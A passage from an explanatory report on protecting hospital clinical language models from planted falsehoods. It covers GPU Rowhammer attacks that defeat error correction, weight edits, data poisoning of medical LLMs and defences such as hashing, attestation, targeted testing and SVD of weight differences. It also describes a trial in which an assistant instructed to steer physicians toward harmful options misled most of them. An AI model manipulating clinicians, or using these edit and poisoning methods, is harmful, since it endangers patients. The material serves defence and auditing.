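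For planted facts, the later Rowhammer attacks matter more, because they give an attacker control of the machine instead of just random bit flips. GPUBreach flips bits in the GPU's page tables, which record where each program's data sits in memory. An ordinary program can then read and write any GPU memory and go on to attack the main processor, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *GPU Rowhammer Attacks Beyond Data Corruption (U. of Toronto)*. With that access, an attacker could write a complete rank-one edit. University of Toronto Mississauga's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability* (2026) reports that the researchers told NVIDIA, Google, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft about the attack in November 2025.

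Two other teams independently took over the host computer through two older NVIDIA cards. Their attacks, one of which is called GDDRHammer, work only when a protection called the IOMMU is off. It is off by default in the computer's start-up settings, according to a passage quoted in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier, 2026).

### How GPUThor got past error correction

After GPUHammer, NVIDIA advised turning on error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra check bits with the data. ECC stopped both GPUHammer and GPUBreach, according to OSG (2026), which coordinates shared computing for researchers. But *GPUThor* (2026), by the GPUHammer team and Rajeev, has since defeated ECC.

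The ECC on these cards corrects one flipped bit in a block and detects two. It allows only certain bit patterns, any two of which differ in at least four places. After one flip, the nearest allowed pattern is still the original, and the hardware restores it. After two flips, the block may be equally far from several allowed patterns, so the hardware reports an error. After three flips, the block may be one flip away from a wrong pattern, in which case the hardware changes the block to that pattern and reports a successful repair.

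GPUThor causes between 500 and 23,500 times as many bit flips as earlier attacks on GPUs, which makes several flips in one block much more likely. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that, with ECC on, the researchers recorded 387 double errors, and two triple errors that the hardware silently repaired to the wrong value. Comparing the loaded weights with a clean copy would reveal such an error, so the article is too pessimistic when it says that nobody will find the wrong weight. A random triple error is also very unlikely to make the model give a wrong dose that looks believable.

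More seriously, an ordinary program took full control of the host computer with ECC on. The researchers confirmed this on four NVIDIA workstation cards, the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. They found no bit flips on cards with HBM, the memory in most of NVIDIA's data centre GPUs, or with the newer GDDR7. However, The Next Web cites a report that the takeover might still work on the A100, a widely used data centre GPU. The researchers say a complete fix needs new memory hardware. They planned to release the attack code on November 15, 2026, so a hospital with one of the four cards should assume that others can now use the method.

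### What each defence covers

No single defence covers all of these attacks. The table gives the expected effect of each defence against each attack, based mostly on how the defence works, because few of these combinations have published tests.

| Defence | Device that writes to memory, as in Eclypsium's attack | Malicious library, as in Stealthium's | Bit flips from another user's program |
|---|---|---|---|
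| Memory access protection | Blocks it if correctly configured | No effect | Doesn't stop the flips, but can limit access to the host |
| Error correction | No effect | No effect | Stops GPUHammer and GPUBreach, but not GPUThor |
| Hashing the loaded weights | Reveals a weight change that is still there | Reveals it, unless the library also fakes the check | Reveals flips in the weights |
| Attestation | May reveal altered device software | Reveals the library only if the report covers it and it isn't on the approved list | No effect |
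| Confidential computing | Should block it | No effect | Blocks GPUHammer's attack on other users |

The standard form of memory access protection is the IOMMU, a part of the processor that limits which areas of main memory each device can use. When enabled, it prevents a compromised network card from writing outside its permitted areas. Enabling it requires little more than a change of settings and some testing, though it can slow data transfers. It can't stop the malicious library, because that runs inside the program that has legitimate access to the weights. An administrator who has taken over the operating system may also be able to turn it off.

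Lin and colleagues found that error correction on the A6000 used 6.5% of the memory, reduced memory bandwidth by up to 12% and slowed machine learning tasks by 3% to 10%. It is still worth having after GPUThor because it blocks the weaker attacks and counts the errors it corrects. A sudden rise in that count can be the first sign of an attack. Error correction does not protect against a deliberate write, because the hardware computes new check bits for the new value.

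### Checking the weights again after loading

A model's weights do not change while it answers questions, so a program can hash them in memory at intervals and compare each hash with one taken after a clean start. The reference hash has to come from memory rather than from the file, because loading may convert the weights to another format or split them across several GPUs.

A program that hashes one gigabyte per second needs 16 seconds to check a 16-gigabyte model. If it checks once an hour, it runs about 0.4% of the time, but it has only about an 8% chance of catching an edit that an attacker installs for five minutes and then removes. Checking every ten minutes raises that chance to about 50%, with the program running 2.7% of the time. Random intervals are better than fixed ones because an attacker who knows the schedule can install and remove the edit between checks.

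Lin and colleagues list checksums, short values computed from the weights, among the defences that others have proposed against bit flips. One simple version would suit rank-one edits. The checker picks a secret random column of numbers $r$, computes $Wr$ for each weight matrix on a clean copy and stores the results. After a rank-one edit, the same calculation gives

$$W^*r - Wr = \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k)^T r$$

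This is zero only if $r$ is orthogonal to $C^{-1}k$, which is extremely unlikely for a random $r$ that the attacker doesn't know. Checking every matrix this way takes about as much calculation as processing one token, so a server could do it every few seconds. Unlike a hash, the check could miss a change so small that rounding hides it.

Either check is only as trustworthy as the program that runs it. An attacker who controls the operating system could direct the checker to a clean copy of the weights. Neither check covers the system prompt or a malicious library that alters the model's calculations without changing the weights.

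### Attestation

With attestation, the hardware produces signed evidence of which software the machine has loaded. A hospital that rents a server can use it in four steps:

1. As the server starts, each stage hashes the next piece of software before running it. The hardware keeps the hashes where later software can add to them but not rewrite them.
2. The hospital sends the server a new random number.
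3. The chip signs the hashes together with that number, using a private key that the chip's maker has vouched for.
4. The hospital checks the signature and the number, then compares the hashes with a list of approved values.

The random number prevents the server from sending an old report made before it was tampered with. The report covers the model only if the loading program also adds a hash of the weights. Otherwise, the report may prove only that the server is running approved software, without identifying the model.

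Attestation usually records only what the machine loaded, so a later edit in memory, like Eclypsium's, would leave the hashes unchanged. A malicious library would also pass if the vendor had included it in the approved version. The main ongoing work is probably maintaining the approved list, which somebody has to update every time a driver, a library or the model changes. If staff routinely accept mismatches after updates, the check loses most of its value.

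### Confidential computing and physical attacks on it

Confidential computing is meant to protect a customer's program from the owner of the server. The processor encrypts the memory of the customer's virtual machine (a simulated computer that behaves like a separate one) and blocks outside access, even by the cloud operator's administrators. Attestation lets the customer confirm that the protection is on before sending any data. NVIDIA's version gives each virtual machine at least one whole GPU, which by itself prevents the sharing that GPUHammer needs. A hospital with a small workload therefore has to pay for a whole GPU.

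This should stop a compromised network card or management controller from editing the weights, though nobody appears to have published a test of it against Eclypsium's attack. It would not stop Stealthium's attack, because the malicious library is inside the protected machine and is protected along with the rest of the program.

People with physical access to the hardware can bypass this protection. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes an attacker who controls the server and fits an interposer, a small circuit between a memory module and the motherboard. The attacker can record encrypted data and later restore the old version, which the processor accepts. The attack works against Intel's TDX and Scalable SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP, the main technologies that protect the processor's side of the system.

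An attacker who replays old data can only restore something that was in memory before, so replay alone does not let them write a chosen false dose. But it undermines the guarantee that memory holds what the program last wrote, and the software that controls the GPU runs from that memory. Fitting the interposer requires physical access, so a remote intruder could not do it, but a data centre technician or someone who tampered with the server before delivery could. A hospital that uses confidential computing therefore still has to trust the provider's physical security.

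### What to ask a cloud provider

A hospital can't inspect a provider's hardware, but it can ask specific questions before signing a contract:

- Does any other customer run programs on the same GPU? The GPUThor researchers advise against sharing one with untrusted users. A dedicated card costs more, because many providers make their money by selling shared time.
- Which GPU is it, is error correction on, and who gets an alert when the number of corrected errors rises?
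- Is the IOMMU on? NVIDIA recommends using it together with error correction.
- Who can log in to the management controller and the DPU, and from which networks?
- Can the hospital request an attestation report with its own random number, and does the report cover the GPU, the software libraries and the model's hash?
- How often does the provider check the weights in memory, and could an administrator of the same server interfere with the check?
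- Who can physically open the servers, and what record does the provider keep of it?

An attestation report that the hospital verifies itself is much stronger evidence than a "yes" on a questionnaire. For a hosted model, the provider may offer only questionnaire answers or an outside auditor's findings, because it treats the weights and server software as trade secrets. The hospital should then get the answers written into the contract.

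A hospital with its own server can take the cheapest steps first. It can reserve the GPU for the clinical model, turn on the IOMMU and error correction, and put the management controller on a network that few people can reach. It can also restart the model regularly from the verified file, which removes any edit that exists only in memory. A malicious library would repeat its edit at the next start, so the hospital should verify both the libraries and the weights at every restart.

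## Testing the model's answers, and whether clinicians notice errors

If checks on the model's file and running memory fail or aren't possible, a hospital can still test the model by asking it questions. But an attacker needs only one false answer, and the tester doesn't know which question will produce it.

### Why an exam score can miss an edit

Suppose a model can state 100,000 medical facts and somebody has edited one of them. A test of 1,000 facts chosen at random has a 1% chance of including the edited one. A 95% chance of catching it would require testing 95,000 facts.

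Side effects improve the odds. If an edit changes $m$ of $N$ facts, a random test of $n$ facts misses all of them with a probability of about

$$\left(1-\frac{m}{N}\right)^n$$

With 50 changed facts, the 1,000-question test still misses everything 61% of the time.

Testers have to compare individual answers, because the total score may not reveal an edit even when the test includes the edited fact. One extra wrong answer in 1,000 lowers a score from 80.0% to 79.9%, while the random choice of questions typically shifts it by about 1.3 points. Perplexity obscures a single error in the same way, and it did not change in the tests by Han and colleagues.

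### Choosing questions by the harm a wrong answer could do

Testers should choose questions about the facts that someone trying to injure patients or shift prescriptions would be likely to change. Maximum doses, contraindications, drug interactions and emergency advice deserve the most attention, because a single wrong answer about them can injure someone quickly.

A hospital could list 2,000 such facts about the drugs and emergencies it deals with most, and ask the model about each one. If there is an 80% chance that the attacker's target is on the list, and the edited model nearly always gives the planted answer to a direct question, the test has an almost 80% chance of revealing that answer. The 80% is a guess, but even a list with a 10% chance of containing the target would be ten times as likely to reveal it as the random test.

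Testing each fact requires several questions. The table shows a possible set for the acetaminophen limit, which is 4,000 milligrams a day for a healthy adult.

| Form | Example | Why ask it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | What is the maximum daily dose of acetaminophen? | Planted facts appear most reliably here |
| Another name | How much paracetamol can an adult take in 24 hours? | The edit may affect one name more than the other |
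| Reversed | Which common painkiller has a daily limit of 4,000 mg? | A one-way edit produces a contradiction |
| Patient case | An adult has taken 3,500 mg today and wants another 1,000 mg. Is that safe? | The false limit may affect advice without appearing in it |
| Special group | The same case in a patient with liver disease | A backdoor may respond only to certain patients |
| Close relative | What is the maximum daily dose of ibuprofen? | Edits tend to leak into neighbouring facts |

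The patient cases are there mainly to show whether a false fact reaches the advice, since direct questions are better at finding one.

Graders should also check for omissions, because an edited model's answer may leave out a contraindication without containing a false sentence. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) is a safety benchmark with 100 real specialist consultations and 1,000 variants of them, for which 29 physicians rated individual actions as beneficial or harmful. PPC Land reports that omissions, such as not recommending a critical test, made up 76.6% of the severely harmful errors.

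The hospital should keep some of its test questions secret and change them from time to time, because someone who publishes an edited model can first run every public benchmark on it and discard any version that fails.

### Comparing the answers with a reference copy and a guideline

Unedited models make mistakes too, and their answers can depend on the wording. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) tested several models on medical exam questions with changed vocabulary and sentence structure. Some older specialist models, such as ClinicalBERT, were particularly sensitive to the changes in structure. In an example from *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026), four models judged a post about vaccines correctly, but all four got it wrong after the researchers inserted a misleading claim. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026)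 points out that an ordinary exam score does not show this fragility, because it records only the final choice.

A wrong answer to one wording of a question doesn't prove that somebody edited the model. Asking a reference copy exactly the same question helps, because ordinary sensitivity to wording should affect both copies alike. The tester can then check a current guideline to see which answer is right.

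| Suspect and reference copy | Suspect and guideline | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | Agree | No sign of an edit to this fact |
| Agree | Disagree | Ordinary error, outdated knowledge, or an edit that is also in the reference copy |
| Disagree | Agree | Honest correction or update, which the supplier should be able to document |
| Disagree | Disagree | Random variation, careless update or malicious edit. Investigate these first |

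The comparison also saves expert time. Software can find most of the disagreements, so a pharmacist needs to read only those and the answers that conflict with the guideline.

Random variation can cause false alarms when testers compare a suspect model with a reference copy. Most systems pick each token partly by chance, so a model that gives its usual answer 90% of the time will disagree with an identical copy in about 18% of single attempts, or about 360 times over 2,000 questions. Repeating each question prevents most of these false alarms. If the reference copy gives the right dose in 10 out of 10 attempts and the suspect in none, chance would produce a split that extreme only about once in 92,000 comparisons, so a 2,000-question test should hardly ever produce one by chance. Smaller differences need a second round of questions before anyone acts on them.

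Asking 2,000 questions in four forms, ten times each, produces 80,000 answers. At two seconds per answer, one server would finish in less than two days, and usually sooner because it can answer many questions at once. On its own server, a hospital can avoid most of this work by making the model always choose its most probable token, or by reading the probabilities directly. Both copies should then run on the same software and hardware because, according to *API-TAIL* (2026), controlled experiments have shown that changing the serving software can alter outputs even when the weights stay fixed.

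After a vendor fine-tunes a model on new guidelines, comparing it with the old version will show hundreds of legitimate differences, which could hide a maliciously changed dose. It is best to compare the model with a clean copy that received the same update. If there isn't one, the tester has to check the differences against the guidelines and ask the vendor to explain any that the update was not meant to cause.

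The comparison can miss a backdoor if no question contains its trigger. Varying the age, pregnancy status, kidney function and hospital department in the patient cases may set off a trigger based on a topic, but the questions are unlikely to include a secret code, because there are nearly 12 million possible five-letter codes alone.

Running the same test on both the finished product, as clinicians use it, and the bare model helps locate a fault. If only the product gives the wrong dose, the fault is probably in the system prompt or the retrieved documents, so auditors don't need to start by inspecting the weights.

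### Watching a hosted model for changes

A hospital that rents a hosted model may have no reference copy, but it can compare the model with its own earlier behaviour. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, describe a remarkably cheap way to do this. They send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the log probabilities that the service reports for the most likely tokens. These numbers fluctuate between identical requests, partly because the server processes other customers' requests in the same batch. So they repeat the request and average each token's log probability, $\bar{a}_i$ before and $\bar{b}_i$ after, over the $n$ tokens seen:

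$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar{a}_i-\bar{b}_i\right|$$

The researchers test whether $S$ is too large to be noise by shuffling the "before" and "after" replies many times and counting how often the shuffled groups differ by at least as much. The method detected changes as small as one step of ordinary fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices. Over more than four months, the method found 37 suspected changes on 189 live endpoints (addresses where a provider serves a model). The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, but two did not reply and two would not give details.

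Providers don't always return log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach did so. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, get round this by looking for prompts where two first tokens are almost equally likely. If the raw scores of the two tokens differ by $\delta$ and the randomness setting, called temperature, is $T$, the model chooses the higher-scoring one with probability

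$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\delta/T}}$$

At temperature $T = 0.01$, a model choosing between two tokens with equal logits picks each 50% of the time, but if one logit is higher by 0.05, it picks that token 99.3% of the time. A tiny change in the weights can therefore make a model that varied between two answers give the same one nearly every time, and anyone can see this from the text alone. To find prompts where the answers were this closely tied, the researchers sent random inputs three times each and kept those that produced different replies. They ran the method on 131 live endpoints and found suitable prompts for most of them.

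Neither test covered knowledge editing. Both suit changes that affect the whole network, but a rank-one edit mainly affects inputs whose keys resemble the edited subject's, so prompting with the letter "x" is unlikely to reveal an edit about insulin. The 2025 method also had trouble detecting LoRA changes, which are low-rank too, but mainly because they were extremely small. A hospital could replace the random prompts with ones that name high-risk drugs. This should help, but nobody appears to have tried it.

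These methods also can't tell a malicious change from new hardware or a revised system prompt. A revised system prompt can itself be malicious. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues list three incidents in 2025 in which the version of xAI's Grok on the social network X ran with a modified system prompt. xAI blamed two of the incidents on rogue employees.

### Poisoned models with normal exam scores

The best-known evidence that medical benchmarks miss planted falsehoods comes from *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), in which Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated an attack on The Pile, a large public collection of training text. They chose 60 topics, 20 each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. According to TechSpot, these topics are mentioned more than 14 million times in The Pile. Much of that text comes from PubMed, which has editorial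 controls, but a significant share comes from web pages that anyone could have written.

The researchers had GPT-3.5 write false medical articles, at less than $100 per 50,000. They then trained their own models from scratch, mixing the articles into the training text. They did not poison GPT-4 or Llama 2, although a summary by NYU Langone, the team's institution, gives that impression. They trained one clean and six poisoned models, with 1.3 billion weights each, on 31.4 billion tokens, and false articles made up 0.5% or 1% of the poisoned models' training text. Larger models, with four billion weights and 104.7 billion training tokens, had smaller proportions of false articles. People then read hundreds of passages that the models had generated from openings such as a drug's name followed by "risks", and judged whether they were harmful.

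The poisoned models produced more harmful text about the targeted topics and, according to TechSpot, about other medical subjects. The smallest share of poisoned text with a statistically significant effect was 0.001% of the training tokens. For the larger models, that is about a million tokens, or roughly 1,700 average-length articles, which would cost less than four dollars to generate.

The evidence for the 0.001% result is real but not strong. Carew, who summarised the research for physicians, puts the increase in harmful answers at about 5%, with P = 0.038. If the dose had no effect, a difference that large would still arise by chance about once in 26 comparisons, and the team tested several progressively lower doses, which makes a chance result more likely. They also used only one training collection. The results at higher doses are more secure, so the exact threshold matters less than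 the finding that a small share of bad text was enough to increase harmful answers.

The poisoned models matched the clean ones on five medical benchmarks with 6,493 questions in total, including MedQA, which uses questions in the style of medical licensing exams. This supports the warning about exam scores, but models this small usually do little better than guessing on such exams, so their scores had little room to fall. A larger model's scores could fall more visibly. The sampling calculation applies to models of any size and is a better reason to distrust exam scores when somebody has changed a single fact.

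### Screening answers against a graph of medical facts

Alber and colleagues also built a program that checks what a model writes, whatever the model may have learned. It uses a knowledge graph, which is a collection of facts stored as triples of the same kind that editors use, such as "aspirin, may treat, headache". The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* gives the details:

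1. GPT-4 reads a passage and extracts its medical claims as triples.
2. A small language model trained on PubMed searches matches the wording of each triple to the closest terms in the graph, so that "lung cancer" can match "lung carcinoma".
3. The program looks for the resulting triple in the graph. If it is there, the claim counts as true, and otherwise as false.
4. If the original claim contained a negation, the program reverses the result. "Aspirin does not treat haemorrhagic stroke" comes out as true because the graph has no triple saying that it does.

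The graph, BIOS, held 21,706 concepts and 416,302 relations after the team removed synonyms. UMLS, a US collection of medical terms, worked worse because it contained only about 11% of the true relations in the test.

The screen caught 91.9% of harmful passages, and 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful. The second figure would be far lower in a hospital, where a much smaller share of passages would be harmful. The published precision, recall and accuracy imply that about 71% of the test passages were harmful and that the screen flagged about 56% of the harmless ones, or about 22% when manual extraction replaced GPT-4. Among 1,000 clinical answers of which one is dangerous, the version using GPT-4 would probably catch the dangerous one and wrongly flag about 560 others. That is too many false alarms for routine use on a ward, but the screen might still be useful for sorting test answers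 before a pharmacist reads them.

The screen would partly carry over to models with edited weights, because it checks the text regardless of how the falsehood got into the model. It should reject a claim that insulin treats hypoglycaemia, provided that the graph doesn't contain the same error. But the relation types that Alber and colleagues list, such as "may treat", "may cause" and "contraindication", can't express a number, so the program has no obvious way to check a maximum dose. It also couldn't flag a recommendation of beta blockers as the first choice for high blood pressure, because "beta blockers may treat hypertension" is true. It would also miss the omission of a warning, because it only checks claims that appear in the text.

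The 91.9% also comes from models that had learned misinformation about whole topics. The screen has several chances to catch an error in a long passage with several false claims, but an edited model might make only one false claim in an otherwise correct answer. Nobody appears to have tested the screen on edited models, where its catch rate would depend mostly on the kind of fact the attacker chose.

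### Asking a second model to check the first

A second language model can read every answer and interpret doses, and it costs much less than a pharmacist. How well it works depends heavily on the information it is given.

In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) started with 193 correct records of AI agents working in a simulated hospital record system and made 416 faulty copies, each with one planted error. The errors included orders for the wrong patient, doses ten times too high or too low, and skipped laboratory checks. Six open models then judged the correct and faulty versions separately. The useful measure is how much more often a judge flags the faulty version than the correct original, because a judge that flags everything would also catch every error.

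Judges that saw only the task and the final answer scored about zero on this measure and flagged 56% of the correct versions. When they could also see the agent's actions and the data the record system had returned, they scored between 0.68 and 0.81, and false alarms fell to 7%. Adding the agent's reasoning did not help overall, and it lowered the detection of misreported clinical values by 0.18. Edited models can also generate plausible support for a planted fact, so a checker should probably see the evidence but not the suspect model's explanation.

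MedGemma, a version of Google's Gemma 3 with medical training, did worse than the general version and was the only judge to miss dangerous overdoses. The best result came from combining the judges with a rule-based program that could see the whole patient record, which caught 97% of the planted errors. This figure is probably optimistic, because the program's rules covered the kinds of errors that were planted. But a dose limit written into a rule has an advantage over a second model, because editing a network's weights can't change it.

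Other studies give reasons to check an AI judge's verdicts. Afrasyab (2026), in *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, compared an AI judge with three physicians who did not know its verdicts. The judge flagged every answer the physicians considered unsafe, but also 45% of those they considered safe. With a second judge from another company, the measured benefit of the safety measure Afrasyab was testing fell from 24.7 to 13.1 percentage points. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison of five AI judges with clinicians in which even the best judge matched the clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria, and combining the judges helped little.

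One reason is that models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this tendency is stronger among accurate models, and among models that share a developer or base architecture. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that a cheaper kind of automatic judge was wrong in the same places as the language models. According to *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), checking for contradictions misses consistent errors that models share, because the models never contradict each other about them.

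When one model is used to check another, shared errors are less of a problem for finding edits than for finding ordinary mistakes. An independent model is unlikely to repeat a dose that somebody planted in the other, so the two should disagree. They would agree if both came from the same altered base model, which is easy to miss when two vendors sell it under different names. A hospital should therefore pick a checker from another developer with a different base model, and ask both vendors which models their products were built from. The two models could also agree if the planted claim is a common misconception that the checker learned from its own training data.

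### Checking answers against documents

A checker that reads the current guideline doesn't have to rely on memory. In Ghafouri's experiment, showing judges the actual record data produced an average gain of 0.39, which suggests that giving the checker the guideline is worth the effort.

Giving the guideline to the suspect model is less dependable. Alber and colleagues searched more than 23 million PubMed abstracts for the one closest to each prompt and placed it before the prompt, but the poisoned model did not produce significantly less harmful text. Telling the model to follow the best evidence didn't help significantly, nor did fine-tuning a more heavily poisoned model on 16,407 medical questions and answers. They caution that their models had never learned to follow instructions or to make good use of added text, and the retrieval test used only 30 prompts. A modern clinical model should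 do better, but it may still apply a guideline incompletely.

It is safer to have a separate program check the clinical model's answers. The program fetches the guideline and compares its dose, patient group and warnings with the answer. The guideline collection needs its own access controls, because someone who can edit both the model and the guidelines can make them agree. For doses, a hospital may already have most of what it needs in its prescribing software, if that software refuses or questions orders above a set limit.

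### Physicians with a misleading assistant

Manufacturers and regulators often rely on clinicians to catch the software's errors. *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do, with 225 physicians from 42 countries who worked in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain and nerve injuries. The physicians made diagnostic and treatment decisions on anonymised real cases with an AI assistant. Each physician unknowingly used the same model under two conditions. The researchers had instructed it to steer physicians towards the correct options in one condition and towards harmful options in the other. Experts had agreed beforehand which options were correct and which were harmful.

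| Result | Helpful instructions | Harmful instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful decisions | 2% | 49% |
| Correct decisions | 83% | 25% |
| Physicians who made at least one harmful decision | 21 of 225 | 190 of 225 |

The percentages cover 2,485 decision points at which the model tried to steer the physician. After adjusting for other factors, the harmful instructions raised the rate of harmful decisions by 47 percentage points (95% confidence interval 43 to 51). More experienced physicians were not clearly better protected. Of the 190 physicians who made a harmful decision with the misleading assistant, 141 reported nothing unusual about it, and only two physicians said they suspected systematic steering or manipulation.

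The trial is close to a direct test of one attack, in which someone changes a clinical product's system prompt, but it is less direct evidence about edited weights. The misleading model had a goal and could choose its arguments during the conversation, whereas a model edited to give a false dose repeats that error and may give correct advice about everything else. The edited model would probably be less persuasive, so the 49% should not be used to estimate the harm from an edit. The 2% is also not what an ordinary assistant would achieve, because the comparison model was instructed to steer towards the right answer.

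An edit may be harder to notice than the errors of Barrit and colleagues' assistant. Their model misled the same physician repeatedly, and three quarters of those it harmed still reported nothing. An edited model might give a physician only one wrong answer in a month, about a single drug. Some planted facts would be easier to catch, because most physicians know that insulin doesn't treat low blood sugar. The study's physicians were also working on anonymised cases, and their decisions did not pass through a pharmacist or nurse as a real order would.

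### Other trials of over-reliance

Smaller trials had similar results with assistants that made mistakes instead of pursuing a goal, which makes those assistants more like an edited model. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, physicians worked through invented cases and could consult GPT-4o. For one group, the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors into its suggestions. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the 44 physicians consulted the model, and that those who received the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, even though all the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered its weaknesses.

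*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) randomised 111 medical students. Misleading explanations made their diagnoses significantly less accurate, while correct explanations did not significantly improve accuracy compared with no explanation.

Expertise seems to help in some settings. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment in which nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, used an AI tool for skin conditions. Fluent but wrong diagnoses swayed people with more clinical training much less, though they still had some effect. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Barrit and colleagues' result, because they compared specialists with other specialists, and the difference between a layperson and a physician is much larger.

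Clinicians also have reasons not to overrule software even when they doubt it. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) gives the example of an endocrinologist who considers a thyroid nodule benign while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Overruling the tool means writing a justification, reassuring the patient and taking the blame if the tool was right. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research suggesting that physicians who disagree with AI could be more likely to lose a malpractice case. A model that is nearly always right adds to the pressure not to overrule it, because checking it seldom reveals an error.

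A group of clinicians is more likely to report a planted error than any one clinician is. If each clinician who sees a planted dose has a one-in-four chance of reporting it, and they act independently, the chance of at least one report after ten such encounters is 94%. But the reports help the hospital only if they go to someone who can put the same question to a reference copy of the model and who doesn't dismiss the first report as an ordinary AI mistake.

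## Inspecting weights and internal activity for edits

An edit leaves traces in a model's weights and activations, which an auditor with access to the model can inspect. How much the auditor can learn from them depends mainly on having a clean reference copy, because the auditor can then look for the edit mostly by subtracting the copy's values from those of the suspect model. Each published method that works without a clean copy needs some other information instead.

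### Subtracting a clean copy

A hash shows only that two files differ. To find out where, an auditor loads both copies, converts them to the same number format and subtracts each weight matrix from its counterpart:

$$D = W_{\text{suspect}} - W_{\text{clean}}$$

If someone only re-saved the model in another file format, every difference $D$ is zero. After one ROME edit, $D$ is nonzero for only one of the more than 200 large matrices in a model such as Llama-3-8B. In the experiments in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef et al.), MEMIT and AlphaEdit each changed five matrices and MEND changed six. Changes confined to a few MLP matrices therefore suggest knowledge editing, because ordinary training usually changes far more matrices.

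The comparison should also cover the rest of the model folder, including the tokenizer, the settings, the short lists of numbers that rescale each layer's activity, and any extra component that might hold added facts.

### What singular value decomposition shows

Singular value decomposition (SVD) shows how simple a difference is. It writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, ordered from the largest to the smallest:

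$$D = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^T + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^T + \dots$$

Each $u$ is a column vector and each $v^T$ is a row vector, both of length one, and the singular value $\sigma$ is the size of the piece. The rank of the matrix is the number of singular values above zero.

Take again the layer with two-number keys, where an edit made the key $(1,0)$ return $(0,1)$. The difference between the edited and original matrices is

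$$D = \begin{pmatrix}-1&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix} = 1.41\begin{pmatrix}-0.71\\0.71\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Only one singular value, 1.41, is above zero, so the rank is one. The row $(1,0)$ is the key of the edited subject. If the editor had also added a correction of $(0.5,0.5)$ for the key $(0,1)$, the second singular value would be 0.71 and the rank would be two.

Model files store rounded numbers, so the remaining singular values are small instead of zero. A useful measure is the share of the total squared change that comes from the largest singular value, $\sigma_1^2/(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2+\dots)$. For a ROME edit to GPT-J, this share should be close to 100%. If every entry of the same matrix had changed by an independent random amount, the share would be about 0.05%.

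| What someone did to the model | Matrices that differ | Rank of each difference |
|---|---|---|
| Re-saved it without rounding | None | 0 |
| One ROME edit | One | 1 |
| MEMIT or AlphaEdit edits to $N$ facts at once | A few | Usually $N$ |
| LoRA fine-tuning, merged into the model | Often many | At most the rank the developer chose, often 8 to 64 |
| Full fine-tuning | Nearly all | Usually full |
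| Compression to 4 bits | Nearly all | Usually full |

A low-rank weight change does not prove malice, because merging a LoRA adapter also produces one, and a legitimate correction made with ROME looks the same as a malicious edit. SVD helps show how somebody changed the model, but the auditor still has to find out which fact changed and whether the new version is true.

### From the difference to the edited subject

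The row that SVD extracts is a list of thousands of numbers, which still has to be converted into the name of a drug. Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, developed a method called KSTER that turns such rows into names. They present it as a privacy attack, because if a company edits a model to remove somebody's personal data, anyone with both versions could work out whose data it was. They also propose using it to check that an update contains only the corrections its maker claims.

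The row in a ROME edit is not exactly the subject's key $k$, because the update formula multiplies the key by $C^{-1}$, the inverse covariance of ordinary keys. KSTER reverses this by multiplying the difference by $C$. In the version of the two-number example where ordinary text often used the key $(0.6,0.8)$, the row of the update was about $(1,-0.64)$, which doesn't point at the edited key. Multiplying by $C$ corrects it:

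$$\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.64\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}4.24&4.32\\4.32&6.76\end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix}1.48&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The result points along $(1,0)$, the key of the edited subject.

The same step works for a batch of MEMIT edits. If the columns of $K$ are the keys of the $N$ edited subjects and the columns of $R$ are the corrections, Sun and colleagues show that

$$DC = R\,(I + K^T C^{-1} K)^{-1} K^T$$

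where $I$ is the identity matrix. The auditor does not know $R$, but this doesn't matter, because every row of the right-hand side is a mixture of the keys in $K$ whatever $R$ contains. The first $N$ rows from the SVD of $DC$ therefore span the same space as the edited keys.

To find the names, the auditor needs a list of candidates. For each one, the auditor puts the name into a neutral sentence, runs the clean model and records the key $k_c$. If the columns of $V_N$ are the $N$ directions from SVD, the candidate's score is

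$$\rho = \frac{\lVert V_N^T k_c\rVert}{\lVert k_c\rVert}$$

A score of 1 means the key lies entirely in the edited space, and 0 means it is orthogonal to that space. In the two-number example, the edited key scores 1, the key $(0.6,0.8)$ scores 0.6 and the key $(0,1)$ scores 0. The auditor does not need the editor's exact wording, because Sun and colleagues found that a subject's key stays very similar across sentences.

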